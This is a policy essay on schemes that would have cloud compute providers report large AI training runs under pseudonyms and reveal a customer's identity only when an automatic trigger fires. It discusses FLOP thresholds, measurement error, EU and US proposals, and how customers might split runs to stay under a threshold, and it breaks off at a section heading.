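# Automatic triggers for revealing the identity behind an AI training run

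## What does it mean to reveal a compute customer's identity by automatic rule?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and many developers rent those chips instead of buying them. Since 2023, researchers, Microsoft and the US government have each proposed schemes in which the companies that rent out chips would check who their largest customers are and give a government some of what they learn, including the customers' names. Under a different design, a provider could report a large training run under a pseudonym, a stable label used in place of the customer's legal name, and the name would be released only if a predefined event occurred. Such an event is called a trigger, and giving the name to a specified recipient is called unmasking. The design is automatic only in the sense that, once the trigger has occurred, nobody considers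 whether this particular customer should lose its anonymity.

### Training runs and the companies that rent out the chips

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. The model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, and training software adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) defines a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This definition covers everything from a student's exercise on a laptop to the largest project in the industry.

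The two differ in size, which engineers measure in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (roughly, additions and multiplications of decimal numbers) that the run uses. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the software runs them at 40 percent of that speed. The customer has used 21.6 million chip-hours, and the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can calculate this without seeing the customer's work, and has to estimate only the 40 percent. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies bill by the hour, so the chip-hours are already on the invoice.

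The companies sending those invoices are compute providers. The largest are called hyperscalers: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and a few others. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the share of those three at about two-thirds of a world market then worth roughly $180 billion. Providers' customers range from start-ups to national laboratories. Some of the leading AI developers, however, own their data centers or have an exclusive partnership with a hyperscaler. A pseudonym means little in those cases, because the provider and the customer are the same company or close to it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that oversight duties cover such firms anyway, so that a developer cannot escape them by classing its own use as internal.

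Even without a new law, a provider has an ordinary customer's name, address and billing details, as well as basic technical data on how the provider's hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use this information to tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model for its users) and estimate how much compute the run used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot check which data went into the model or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test. Some providers sell "confidential computing" services designed to prevent them from having that access. Allison and Triolo expect cloud companies to rely on what customers tell them about safety testing and past security breaches. A provider can therefore confirm a name or a quantity of compute from its own records, but a trigger based on what a model can do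 requires information from someone else.

### Where the idea comes from

Banks have had to know their customers for decades. US anti-money-laundering law requires them to identify each client and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), monitor the account and report suspicious activity. Microsoft called for a similar rule for AI in 2023, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim developed the idea the same year. Their scheme would apply above a compute threshold set near the amount used to train the largest models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Training GPT-4 had cost $50 million by one estimate, and only a handful of developers would have reached the threshold. For those customers, the compute provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, its tax number, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, home address and identity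 number.

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, compute providers would keep most customer information themselves and report a customer to the government only if it matched a "high-risk" profile that the government had defined. The scheme therefore already contains a kind of conditional disclosure. The conditions they suggest require different amounts of judgment. A clerk can check whether a customer is on a US sanctions list, and a request for far more compute than current cutting-edge models typically need is close to a numerical threshold. But the provider would have to judge for itself whether a customer has "strong links to a country of concern".

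In a 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, widened the provider's job. They describe four roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. They treat reporting to the authorities as related but distinct. A pseudonymous scheme relies on that separation, because the provider can keep a record tying each large run to a real company, for use after an incident, and send the government only part of it.

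The US government's attempt did not use the distinction. It began with an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders linked to Russia entered US government networks partly through cloud services. Allison and Triolo recount that the work then stalled amid objections from industry, until President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave it a new purpose. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published its proposal. US cloud companies would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account. If a provider knew of a deal with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, it would have 15 calendar days to report it. The proposal did not cover American customers.

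The first report would have given the government the customer's legal name, address, owners, means of payment, email, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would also have included the run's estimated number of operations, expected start and finish, and type of chip, along with the customer's cybersecurity practices and any theft of model weights in the past four years.

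As far as the public record shows, the proposal never took effect. Allison and Triolo expected final rules before the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and in March of that year AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the Department of Commerce text as proposed and not enacted. *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 8 December 2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would again call on the US government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their machines. His renewed call suggests that cloud companies still had no such duty.

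No law anywhere currently sets up a pseudonymous reporting scheme for training runs. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so applying it requires knowing who the customer is. The newest proposal, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), would have providers identify whoever obtains "frontier-scale compute" and whoever ultimately controls it, and would have governments agree on "shared triggers for enhanced due diligence". Such a trigger would start a closer check on a customer whose name the provider already holds, rather than reveal a hidden name to anyone.

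### A report without a name

A pseudonymous scheme could borrow most of its machinery from these proposals. One workable version has six steps.

1. Before renting out a large number of chips, the provider verifies the customer's legal identity and ultimate owners.
2. An identity holder records which pseudonym belongs to which identity. The provider can do this itself, or an independent registry can, or several parties can each keep a fragment that is useless without the others.
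3. The provider counts the compute used under the pseudonym. When a training run reaches the reporting size, the provider sends the regulator the pseudonym and the facts about the run.
4. The regulator follows the pseudonym over time and compares it with others, without learning the name.
5. If a trigger event occurs, an attester certifies that it has occurred.
6. The identity holder gives the name to the regulator.

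For step 4 to work, a customer's pseudonym must stay the same across runs and providers. If the customer received a new label for each run, the regulator could not add the customer's runs together, and if each provider issued its own labels, a customer using two providers would look like two customers.

The Commerce Department's two-part report shows how the information would be divided. The regulator would receive the part about the run under a pseudonym, and the identity holder would keep the part about the customer. The details of the run could still identify the customer, because very few companies train at the largest scale. An official who knows a run's size, start date and make of chip may be able to guess the company from the trade press. A history of stolen weights would narrow the field further if the theft had made the news. A pseudonym therefore protects a customer best when many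 others report similar runs, so the biggest developers get the least protection.

In this design, the rule reveals the customer's identity to a regulator, such as the Commerce Department, and not to the public. The regulator can then question the customer, inspect it or do nothing. The customer's competitors don't learn its identity unless the regulator leaks it.

Customers have reasons to want anonymity even from that office. The scale and timing of a training run are commercially sensitive because they reveal a developer's progress and spending. A group of French AI experts, cited by Allison and Triolo, warned President Macron that the American reporting plans endangered privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The same article links European unease to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US electronic surveillance and to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that made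 it easier for American courts to reach data held on servers abroad. In the US, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer information would bring new privacy risks for customers of American clouds. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Department that it had "grave concerns" on behalf of users who value the security of personal and commercial information.

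A pseudonym only partly answers these objections. It limits the sharing that ITIF objected to, but someone still has to keep a file of names, which a thief could steal or a court could order released. Much of that file exists already, though, because providers need it to send bills. A pseudonym does less to address French worries about dominance, since an American agency would still have the power to unmask a French company. Allison and Triolo suggest instead that each developer report to its own government, that governments share selected information on agreed terms, and that cloud companies only confirm that a notification took place. A scheme could combine this arrangement, which changes who sees the name, with a trigger, which changes when anyone sees it.

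### Rules and standards

A policy for revealing compute customers' identities can release a name automatically after a fixed event, or it can let an official decide case by case. Legal theorists have argued over this kind of choice, between rules and standards, for half a century. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a police officer or a judge has to decide afterwards what was reasonable. An unmasking rule might release the name of any customer whose training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, while the corresponding standard would release it whenever the regulator finds that the run poses a serious risk.

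In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner weighed the benefits and drawbacks of making laws precise. Precise rules are easy to apply and tell people in advance where they stand, but they are hard to draft, fit some cases badly, and go out of date as circumstances change. The last drawback is serious for an identity trigger, because the compute threshold that matches a given risk changes over time. Egan and Heim observe that better algorithms can achieve the same result with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, while growing skill at managing AI's effects would be a reason to raise it. They therefore want regular reviews.

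Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards, case by case. Rules are therefore more useful when the same situation comes up often, as with speeding, because lawmakers work out the answer once and everyone then uses it many times. Frontier training runs are much rarer. If a scheme covers a few dozen runs a year, a competent office could examine every one, and Kaplow's argument from frequency would favour a standard.

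The better argument for automatic triggers is about trust. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a rule as an entrenched generalization, which applies even in cases where the reason behind it does not. A restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to disturb diners also keeps out the quiet, well-trained dog, because the waiter has no authority to make an exception. For Schauer, rules are useful partly because they settle who holds power. A foreign company that fears American surveillance could value this limit on officials' discretion. It may accept a rule that fits its own case badly in return for an assurance that no official can reveal its identity on a hunch or as a favour to a competitor. Speed is a lesser argument for automatic triggers, since identifying a customer after an incident may be urgent and deliberation takes time.

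An automatic trigger protects a customer's anonymity less if the regulator has other ways to learn the name, and not at all if the regulator can order the provider to hand it over at any time.

### The parts of a trigger

"Unmask customers who train very large models" is an aim. Before it can operate as a trigger, somebody has to settle eight things. The table gives an invented example to show how much detail a working trigger needs.

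| Part | What the drafter must settle | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | Training compute under one pseudonym passes a limit |
| Measurer | Who produces the underlying figure | The compute provider, from chip-hours |
| Number | Where the line lies | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Time window | Over what period the count runs | Any 12 consecutive months |
| Attester | Who certifies that the event has happened | An independent auditor of the provider's logs |
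| Recipient | Who gets the identity | One named office of the regulator |
| Amount revealed | How much of the identity file goes over | Legal name and ultimate owners, without payment data |
| Delay | How long after certification the release comes | 15 days, with notice to the customer |

The same party can measure a run and attest to the measurement. In the Commerce proposal, the provider estimated the size of the run and also certified that its report was "true, correct, and complete". Using separate parties costs money but adds a check. The rule's time window determines whether ten medium-sized runs count as ten small events or one large one. A short window lets a customer avoid the trigger by spreading its work out. If compute is added up indefinitely, every long-standing customer eventually crosses the threshold, even if none of its runs was remarkable.

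A drafter can use the last two parts to soften the effects of a crude trigger. The rule can reveal only part of the customer's file, so a regulator who wants to know only whether a customer is American or foreign could receive that fact without the name. A delay gives the customer a chance to point out a mistake, such as two companies' usage recorded under one pseudonym, before a disclosure that can't be undone. The same delay could do harm after an incident, so a sensible drafter would set the delay separately for each trigger.

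### How a trigger goes wrong

A trigger is over-inclusive when it unmasks customers who don't pose the risk it was written for, and under-inclusive when it misses customers who do. For example, a compute threshold meant to catch cyberweapon development could unmask a meteorological institute training an enormous weather-forecasting model. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive amounts of compute, so a group building one could stay pseudonymous indefinitely under the same threshold. A trigger can have both faults at once, and moving the threshold usually reduces one while worsening the other. The number of harmless customers exposed for each dangerous one depends on how rare the dangerous ones are.

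A trigger is gameable when a customer can avoid it, or set it off against somebody else, without changing the risk. For example, a customer can avoid a compute trigger by splitting one training project between two providers, so that each sees only half the compute, and still end up with much the same model. Bank regulators call this structuring. And if any reported incident reveals the identity of the customer behind it, a competitor has a motive to report one.

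Kaplow warned, about the first two faults, that critics of rules often compare a simple rule with a complicated standard and then blame the rule's errors on its being a rule. A rule can be complicated too. For example, the drafter could exempt models trained only on weather data, or require two conditions together. But each addition gives somebody more to verify. To apply the weather exemption, they would have to verify what the model trained on, which a provider cannot see.

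### Who does the judging

Kaplow's point about timing implies that an automatic trigger moves judgement to an earlier stage rather than removing it. The Commerce proposal, for example, covers any large model that meets "technical conditions", and its text sets no compute threshold. The Department would publish the conditions later in interpretive rules, and could presumably revise them. A cloud company applying the conditions might have little to decide, because the officials who chose them would already have determined which foreign developers the government learns about.

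Definitions involve the same kind of choice, though less visibly. Developers often train a model in stages, starting with a long general training and following it with shorter rounds that adapt the model to particular uses. Each stage counts as a training run under the Department's definition, which does not specify whether to add the stages together. If the drafter adds them, a company that adapts somebody else's large model might have to count that model's whole total as its own, but counting them separately lets a developer stay under the threshold by stopping and restarting. The drafter's choice will decide hundreds of later cases without anyone reviewing them.

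The rest of the judgement falls to the attester. In one of the Department's worked examples, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client. Partway through, changes to the training or new insights about the model give the company "reason to believe" that the model will meet the conditions after all, and the 15 days start then. But a company forms that belief gradually, over a series of test results, so it has some freedom to say when the period began. A provider earning millions from the customer has a motive to choose a later date. A regulator acting as attester would have the opposite bias, since it could obtain a name it wanted by certifying the event, and the customer would again depend on official discretion. An outside auditor has neither motive, provided the customer isn't paying the auditor's fee.

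## Should crossing a higher compute threshold reveal the customer?

The simplest automatic trigger uses two compute thresholds and doesn't require anyone to test a model or investigate an accident. When a training run passes the lower threshold, the compute provider reports it under the customer's pseudonym. If the run also passes the higher one, the identity holder releases the customer's name. With thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the regulator would see the size and timing of every run above the first and learn which companies were behind the runs above the second.

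The EU's AI Act also has two compute levels. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must then keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". The developer must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Act shows what happens when serious legal duties depend on a FLOP count, but it doesn't test unmasking, because developers give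 their names from the start.

### Counting the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describe two ways of measuring a run. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. For Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, it is close to 10¹⁵ operations a second for 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training software achieves. For language models it is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

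The second method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mainly its weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fuller calculation, which includes the extra work that long texts require, gives a slightly higher figure of 4.06 × 10²⁵. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those active parameters.

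Designers of a pseudonymous scheme have good reason to prefer the hardware method, because the provider can apply it alone. The other method needs the parameter and token counts, which developers often keep secret and which could identify the customer. A report of a run with 405 billion parameters would have pointed to Meta as soon as Llama 3.1 came out. Erben and colleagues also prefer the hardware method for regulation in general, because it is simple and works for any training technique. But they also propose that developers report the figures from both methods, so that a regulator can check one against the other.

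If the 10,000 chips in the earlier example are H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. They pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days, roughly a third of the way through the 90-day run. They would need 289 days to reach 10²⁶, while recent large runs have mostly taken two to four months. A customer who wants to pass 10²⁶ in four months needs about 24,000 H100s. The table gives the number of days to each threshold for two sizes of cluster.

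| H100 chips | Utilisation | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 58 | 579 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 29 | 289 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 19 | 193 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 6 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 3 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 2 | 19 |

The date when the customer's identity is revealed depends on the provider's estimate of utilisation. Suppose the provider assumes 40 percent for a customer with 100,000 chips, but the true figure is 36 percent. The provider would calculate that the run passes the 10²⁶ threshold on day 29, when it would actually pass it on day 32. If the customer finishes on day 30, its identity is revealed even though the run never reached the threshold.

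Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the provider's estimate would be out by a factor of two. Where the provider can't tell which format a chip was using, Erben and colleagues advise assuming the smaller one, and accept that this may overstate the total. This is a cautious choice for a safety regulator, but a customer that wants to stay anonymous might be identified at half the official threshold.

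Using both methods reduces the error without removing it. Across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), and they accept errors of this size because compute thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for deciding which models deserve a closer look, since an official can later drop the matter, but a released name can't be taken back. If the hardware gives 8.5 × 10²⁵ and the parameters give 1.19 × 10²⁶, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁶, and the customer would be identified because the estimate exceeded a 10²⁶ threshold by 0.6 percent.

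A drafter could therefore let the provider assume 60 percent utilisation for the pseudonymous report and file it early, because a mistaken report does little harm. The rule could then require a measured figure, with a margin in the customer's favour, before unmasking. The attester would not need a log for every chip, which would be unwieldy in a cluster of 100,000 where some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster: how many chips took part, how heavily the software used them, and for how long.

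The attester also has to know which operations belong to the run. A provider's meter counts everything the customer does on the rented chips, including experiments later abandoned. Erben and colleagues would exclude those experiments. They would count a computation if it changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. In their example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

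They disagree with the AI Act about synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. They would exclude the compute used to produce it where other developers could reuse the data, whereas a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A provider that can't see the customer's code can't apply either rule. It can measure all the training compute used under a pseudonym, which overstates the amount used for any single model, or accept the customer's own account of what went into the model.

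The American proposal left open how to treat a company that adapts someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If an unmasking rule used the same threshold, a hospital that spent 10²⁴ FLOP adapting a 10²⁶ FLOP model would keep its pseudonym. But a customer could also spend up to a third of the original compute adapting a model before anyone learned its name. The next section covers other ways of keeping the counted compute low.

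### When the name should come out

A developer learns only gradually how much compute a run will use. Erben and colleagues divide this process into six "knowledge points" and describe the timings as approximate.

| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What the developer knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | How much compute is available; a rough parameter count |
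| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The model's design, the amount of data, a draft training plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Which settings work, from small trial runs |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips set aside for it |
| Training start | Day 0 | The first real measurements |
| Training completion | Typically 2–6 months later | The exact total |

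A trigger could fire as soon as a customer reserves the chips. This would give the regulator the most warning, but a reservation shows only what the customer could do. A company that reserves 30,000 H100s for a year has enough capacity for a training run of nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It may instead plan to train a dozen smaller models or spend most of the year running a finished model for its users, and it may cancel the reservation. A trigger at this stage would reveal the identities of all these customers, along with the few that were about to train at the largest scale.

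Erben and colleagues favour the fourth point for notifying a regulator. By then the developer has tested its plan and committed its money, but hasn't yet used most of the compute. They think this fits Article 52 of the AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the Commission's guidelines require the notice to include the estimated compute and how it was calculated.

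It is awkward for an automatic rule to depend on what the customer knows, because someone has to decide when the customer knew it. The study gives three different ranges for that moment: days to two weeks before training in its table, one to three weeks in one part of its summary, and three to four weeks in another. It explains that developers differ and disclose little about how they plan. If specialists can't be more exact than that, a compute provider or an auditor will find the moment hard to certify.

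A running total avoids the problem. The provider adds up the compute as the customer uses it, and the trigger fires when the total passes the threshold. The trigger then depends on measured compute, subject to the errors already described, and no customer loses its anonymity over a plan it abandoned. However, training is well under way by then, and a long reporting period makes this worse because large clusters work so fast. A run on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day. If the provider then had two weeks to report it, the total would be nearly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the regulator heard anything. A reporting period of one or two days would suit a running total better, and the provider could probably meet that deadline using its billing system.

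Waiting until training is complete gives the most accurate compute figure. Erben and colleagues consider this too late for preventive oversight, and it is too late if the regulator wants the power to stop a run. But an unreleased model can do less harm than one in public use, and a regulator that mainly wants to talk to the developer before release could wait until training ends to learn its name.

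The study recommends a first notice when the developer allocates the compute, a fuller one after training, and a third when the model is final. This could be adapted to a scheme with pseudonyms. The first notice would give the regulator the forecast and the pseudonym so that it could prepare, and the name would follow only if the running total of compute passed the higher threshold. If the forecast was wrong and the run stayed below that threshold, the customer's name would not be revealed.

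This works as long as training runs have a beginning and an end. Some developers may be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating one model indefinitely. Erben and colleagues propose that such a developer notify the regulator when it commits to a programme it expects to pass the threshold within a set time. An unmasking rule could instead count the compute used in any 12-month period, which would again rely on a measurement rather than the developer's expectation.

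### How many customers would lose their anonymity?

Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for three dates, the last in August 2026. Including uncertainty, their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates. They concluded that the threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended raising it to 10²⁶. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

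Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were probably below that threshold but couldn't rule out. The newest models on the list date from around the middle of 2025, so the number by December 2026 must be higher, perhaps much higher. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

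A higher threshold would cover far fewer of the models on Epoch AI's list. The list gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those are above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Five or six models are within about 20 percent of 10²⁵, so a modest error could change whether they count as crossing that threshold. Epoch AI estimated many of its figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A provider should be able to measure compute considerably more accurately from its own usage records, which is one argument for having it do the measuring.

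These figures count models, but an unmasking rule exposes customers. The 33 models come from about a dozen developers. Since a pseudonym has to stay the same from run to run, a regulator that learns the name behind one run learns it for all the others. OpenAI accounts for eight or nine of the models, but it could lose its anonymity only once. Several developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, also have large data centers of their own, where a pseudonym would hide little. The customers with the most to lose are smaller companies that rent their chips, such as France's Mistral, whose two models are listed at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ would have unmasked Mistral, but one of 10²⁶ would not.

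Public counts can also miss customers. They leave out any run whose developer never announced a model, whether the run failed or the developer kept the model for internal use. A compute trigger would catch these runs, which may be the ones a regulator knows least about.

Nobody can say with much confidence how many of the unmasked customers would be harmless, because, as Erben and colleagues concede, the link between a model's capabilities and the risk it poses is poorly understood. But the list gives some idea. It includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3), a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, which OpenAI released in 2023 and newer models have since overtaken. A threshold of 10²⁵ is far too broad for finding customers who might be building something dangerous. The case for 10²⁶ is better, because the regulator would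 mostly learn who is working at the frontier, where nobody yet knows what the models can do.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has criticised compute thresholds because, in her view, the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, and small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept part of this, but argue that the EU's threshold doesn't need to be perfect because the Commission can also designate a model below it that is as capable as the most advanced ones. (A developer above the threshold can argue that its model should be exempt, which a later section considers.) This defence doesn't work for an automatic unmasking rule, because an official would have to judge individual cases to designate customers below the threshold, and the rule was supposed to prevent that. A compute trigger therefore has to be more accurate than the EU's threshold, or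 be combined with other triggers.

### Why a fixed number ages

Any compute threshold that a drafter picks will become outdated, for two reasons that have opposite effects. The first is that developers use more compute each year. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest run can reach today will be a tenth of the size of the largest run in 17 to 20 months.

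Model counts support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a conservative case of 10 and an aggressive case of 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030. Epoch had found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP about 18 months before the start of 2027, so raising the threshold tenfold would have delayed the problem by about 18 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

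The second reason, which Egan and Heim gave, is that better algorithms need less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model in a late stage of training that taught the model to reason, and got a far larger improvement than that share would suggest. Newer models can also do better by working longer on each answer, which uses compute after training that the trigger doesn't count. Over time, a customer below any fixed threshold can build increasingly capable models without revealing its name.

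Growing budgets are a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The choice depends on why the regulator wants the customer's name. If it wants to know who is training the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. Finding out who could build a model with a particular dangerous ability requires lowering the threshold as that ability takes less compute to achieve, which will expose more customers every year. Erben and colleagues choose the first aim and would lower a threshold only as a last resort, since doing so would cover many older models. An identity trigger should probably follow the same approach, because compute is a reasonable guide to who is at the frontier but a poor one to whether a model has any particular ability.

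The EU's experience suggests that keeping a threshold up to date is harder than agreeing that it is out of date. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes it necessary, and the Commission can do so by itself through a delegated act. By July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later it had still not committed to a change.

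A separate law amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, but it mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions. The 10²⁵ threshold had applied since August 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, points out that the law rolled back nothing already in force. There is no public sign of a delegated act either. As far as the record shows, the threshold did not change in 2026, and the Commission began enforcing it after experts and governments had been asking for a revision for at least a year.

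Erben and colleagues compare three ways to improve the threshold. A dynamic threshold would follow the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵, and six of the 25 models with an Epoch AI figure would have exceeded it. This is the most automatic option, and a pseudonymous scheme would make it easier to operate because the regulator would see the size of every large run without needing to know the customer's identity. But a customer couldn't tell in advance whether its own run would cross the threshold, since that would depend on its competitors' runs. A leading developer could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

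Scheduled reviews are more predictable. The regulator would reconsider the threshold once or twice a year, after consulting industry and technical experts. If it did so every six months, it would have to allow for a doubling of compute each time it set a new threshold. Customers could plan around the review dates, which is mostly an advantage, but a customer that expected the threshold to rise might delay a run until after the review to stay anonymous.

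Under continuous assessment, a permanent expert body could change the threshold whenever the evidence called for it. Erben and colleagues lean towards this option in the body of their study, although their summary recommends reviews twice a year. Continuous assessment would respond fastest to a sudden advance in algorithms, and it may well be the best choice for classifying models. It has a serious flaw for unmasking customers, because the body could see pseudonymous runs approaching the threshold and lower it slightly to obtain a name it wanted. The rule would still look automatic, but the customer's anonymity would again depend on official discretion. Scheduled reviews carry less of this risk, and a published formula carries the least.

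Any scheme that changes its threshold needs a rule for which runs the new threshold applies to. Raising the threshold can't restore the anonymity of customers who have already lost it, and lowering it could expose customers who finished training months earlier and had relied on the old one. The simplest protection is to judge each run by the threshold in force on the day it began. Customers who train continuously have no such day, so the rule would have to set their threshold separately for each counting period.

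## Can customers stay below a compute threshold to keep their anonymity?

A customer can keep its name from the regulator by training a smaller model. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ obeys the rule and gives up little, because a model's performance improves only gradually with compute. The customer could still train the larger model by splitting up the run, which is called structuring. It can also start from a model that somebody else has already trained, so that most of the compute behind the result doesn't count toward its own total.

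### Detecting a divided run

Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could detect most structuring with data they already hold. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, that these providers know who their customers are and record each job's chips, duration and network traffic, and that developers want to finish a model within about 18 months. Providers would also report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. This arrangement is close to the pseudonymous scheme described earlier, and they acknowledge that only parts of it exist.

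They divide structuring into three kinds:

- **Sequential:** the customer breaks a run into consecutive jobs, each starting from the partly trained model that the last one produced.
- **Disaggregated:** several accounts or providers train copies of the model at the same time and periodically combine what the copies have learned.
- **Masking:** the customer makes training look like something else, such as a weather simulation or a finished model answering its users.

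In the first step of their test, the provider compares each job's total compute, speed in operations per second and bandwidth between machines with a limit for each. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. For total compute, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at this stage, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, so that the pieces of a divided run are still flagged.

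The test then adds up the compute of one customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined compute or speed is over its limit, an inspector looks at the customer.

According to the paper, masking fails against this test because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. That seems right for total compute. But for the same reason, a genuine weather simulation will also set off the test if it is large enough.

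The whole case is theoretical, since Seferis and Fist did not try the test on real workloads. They point out that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. Nobody yet knows how often the test would flag a harmless customer.

### When a false alarm costs a name

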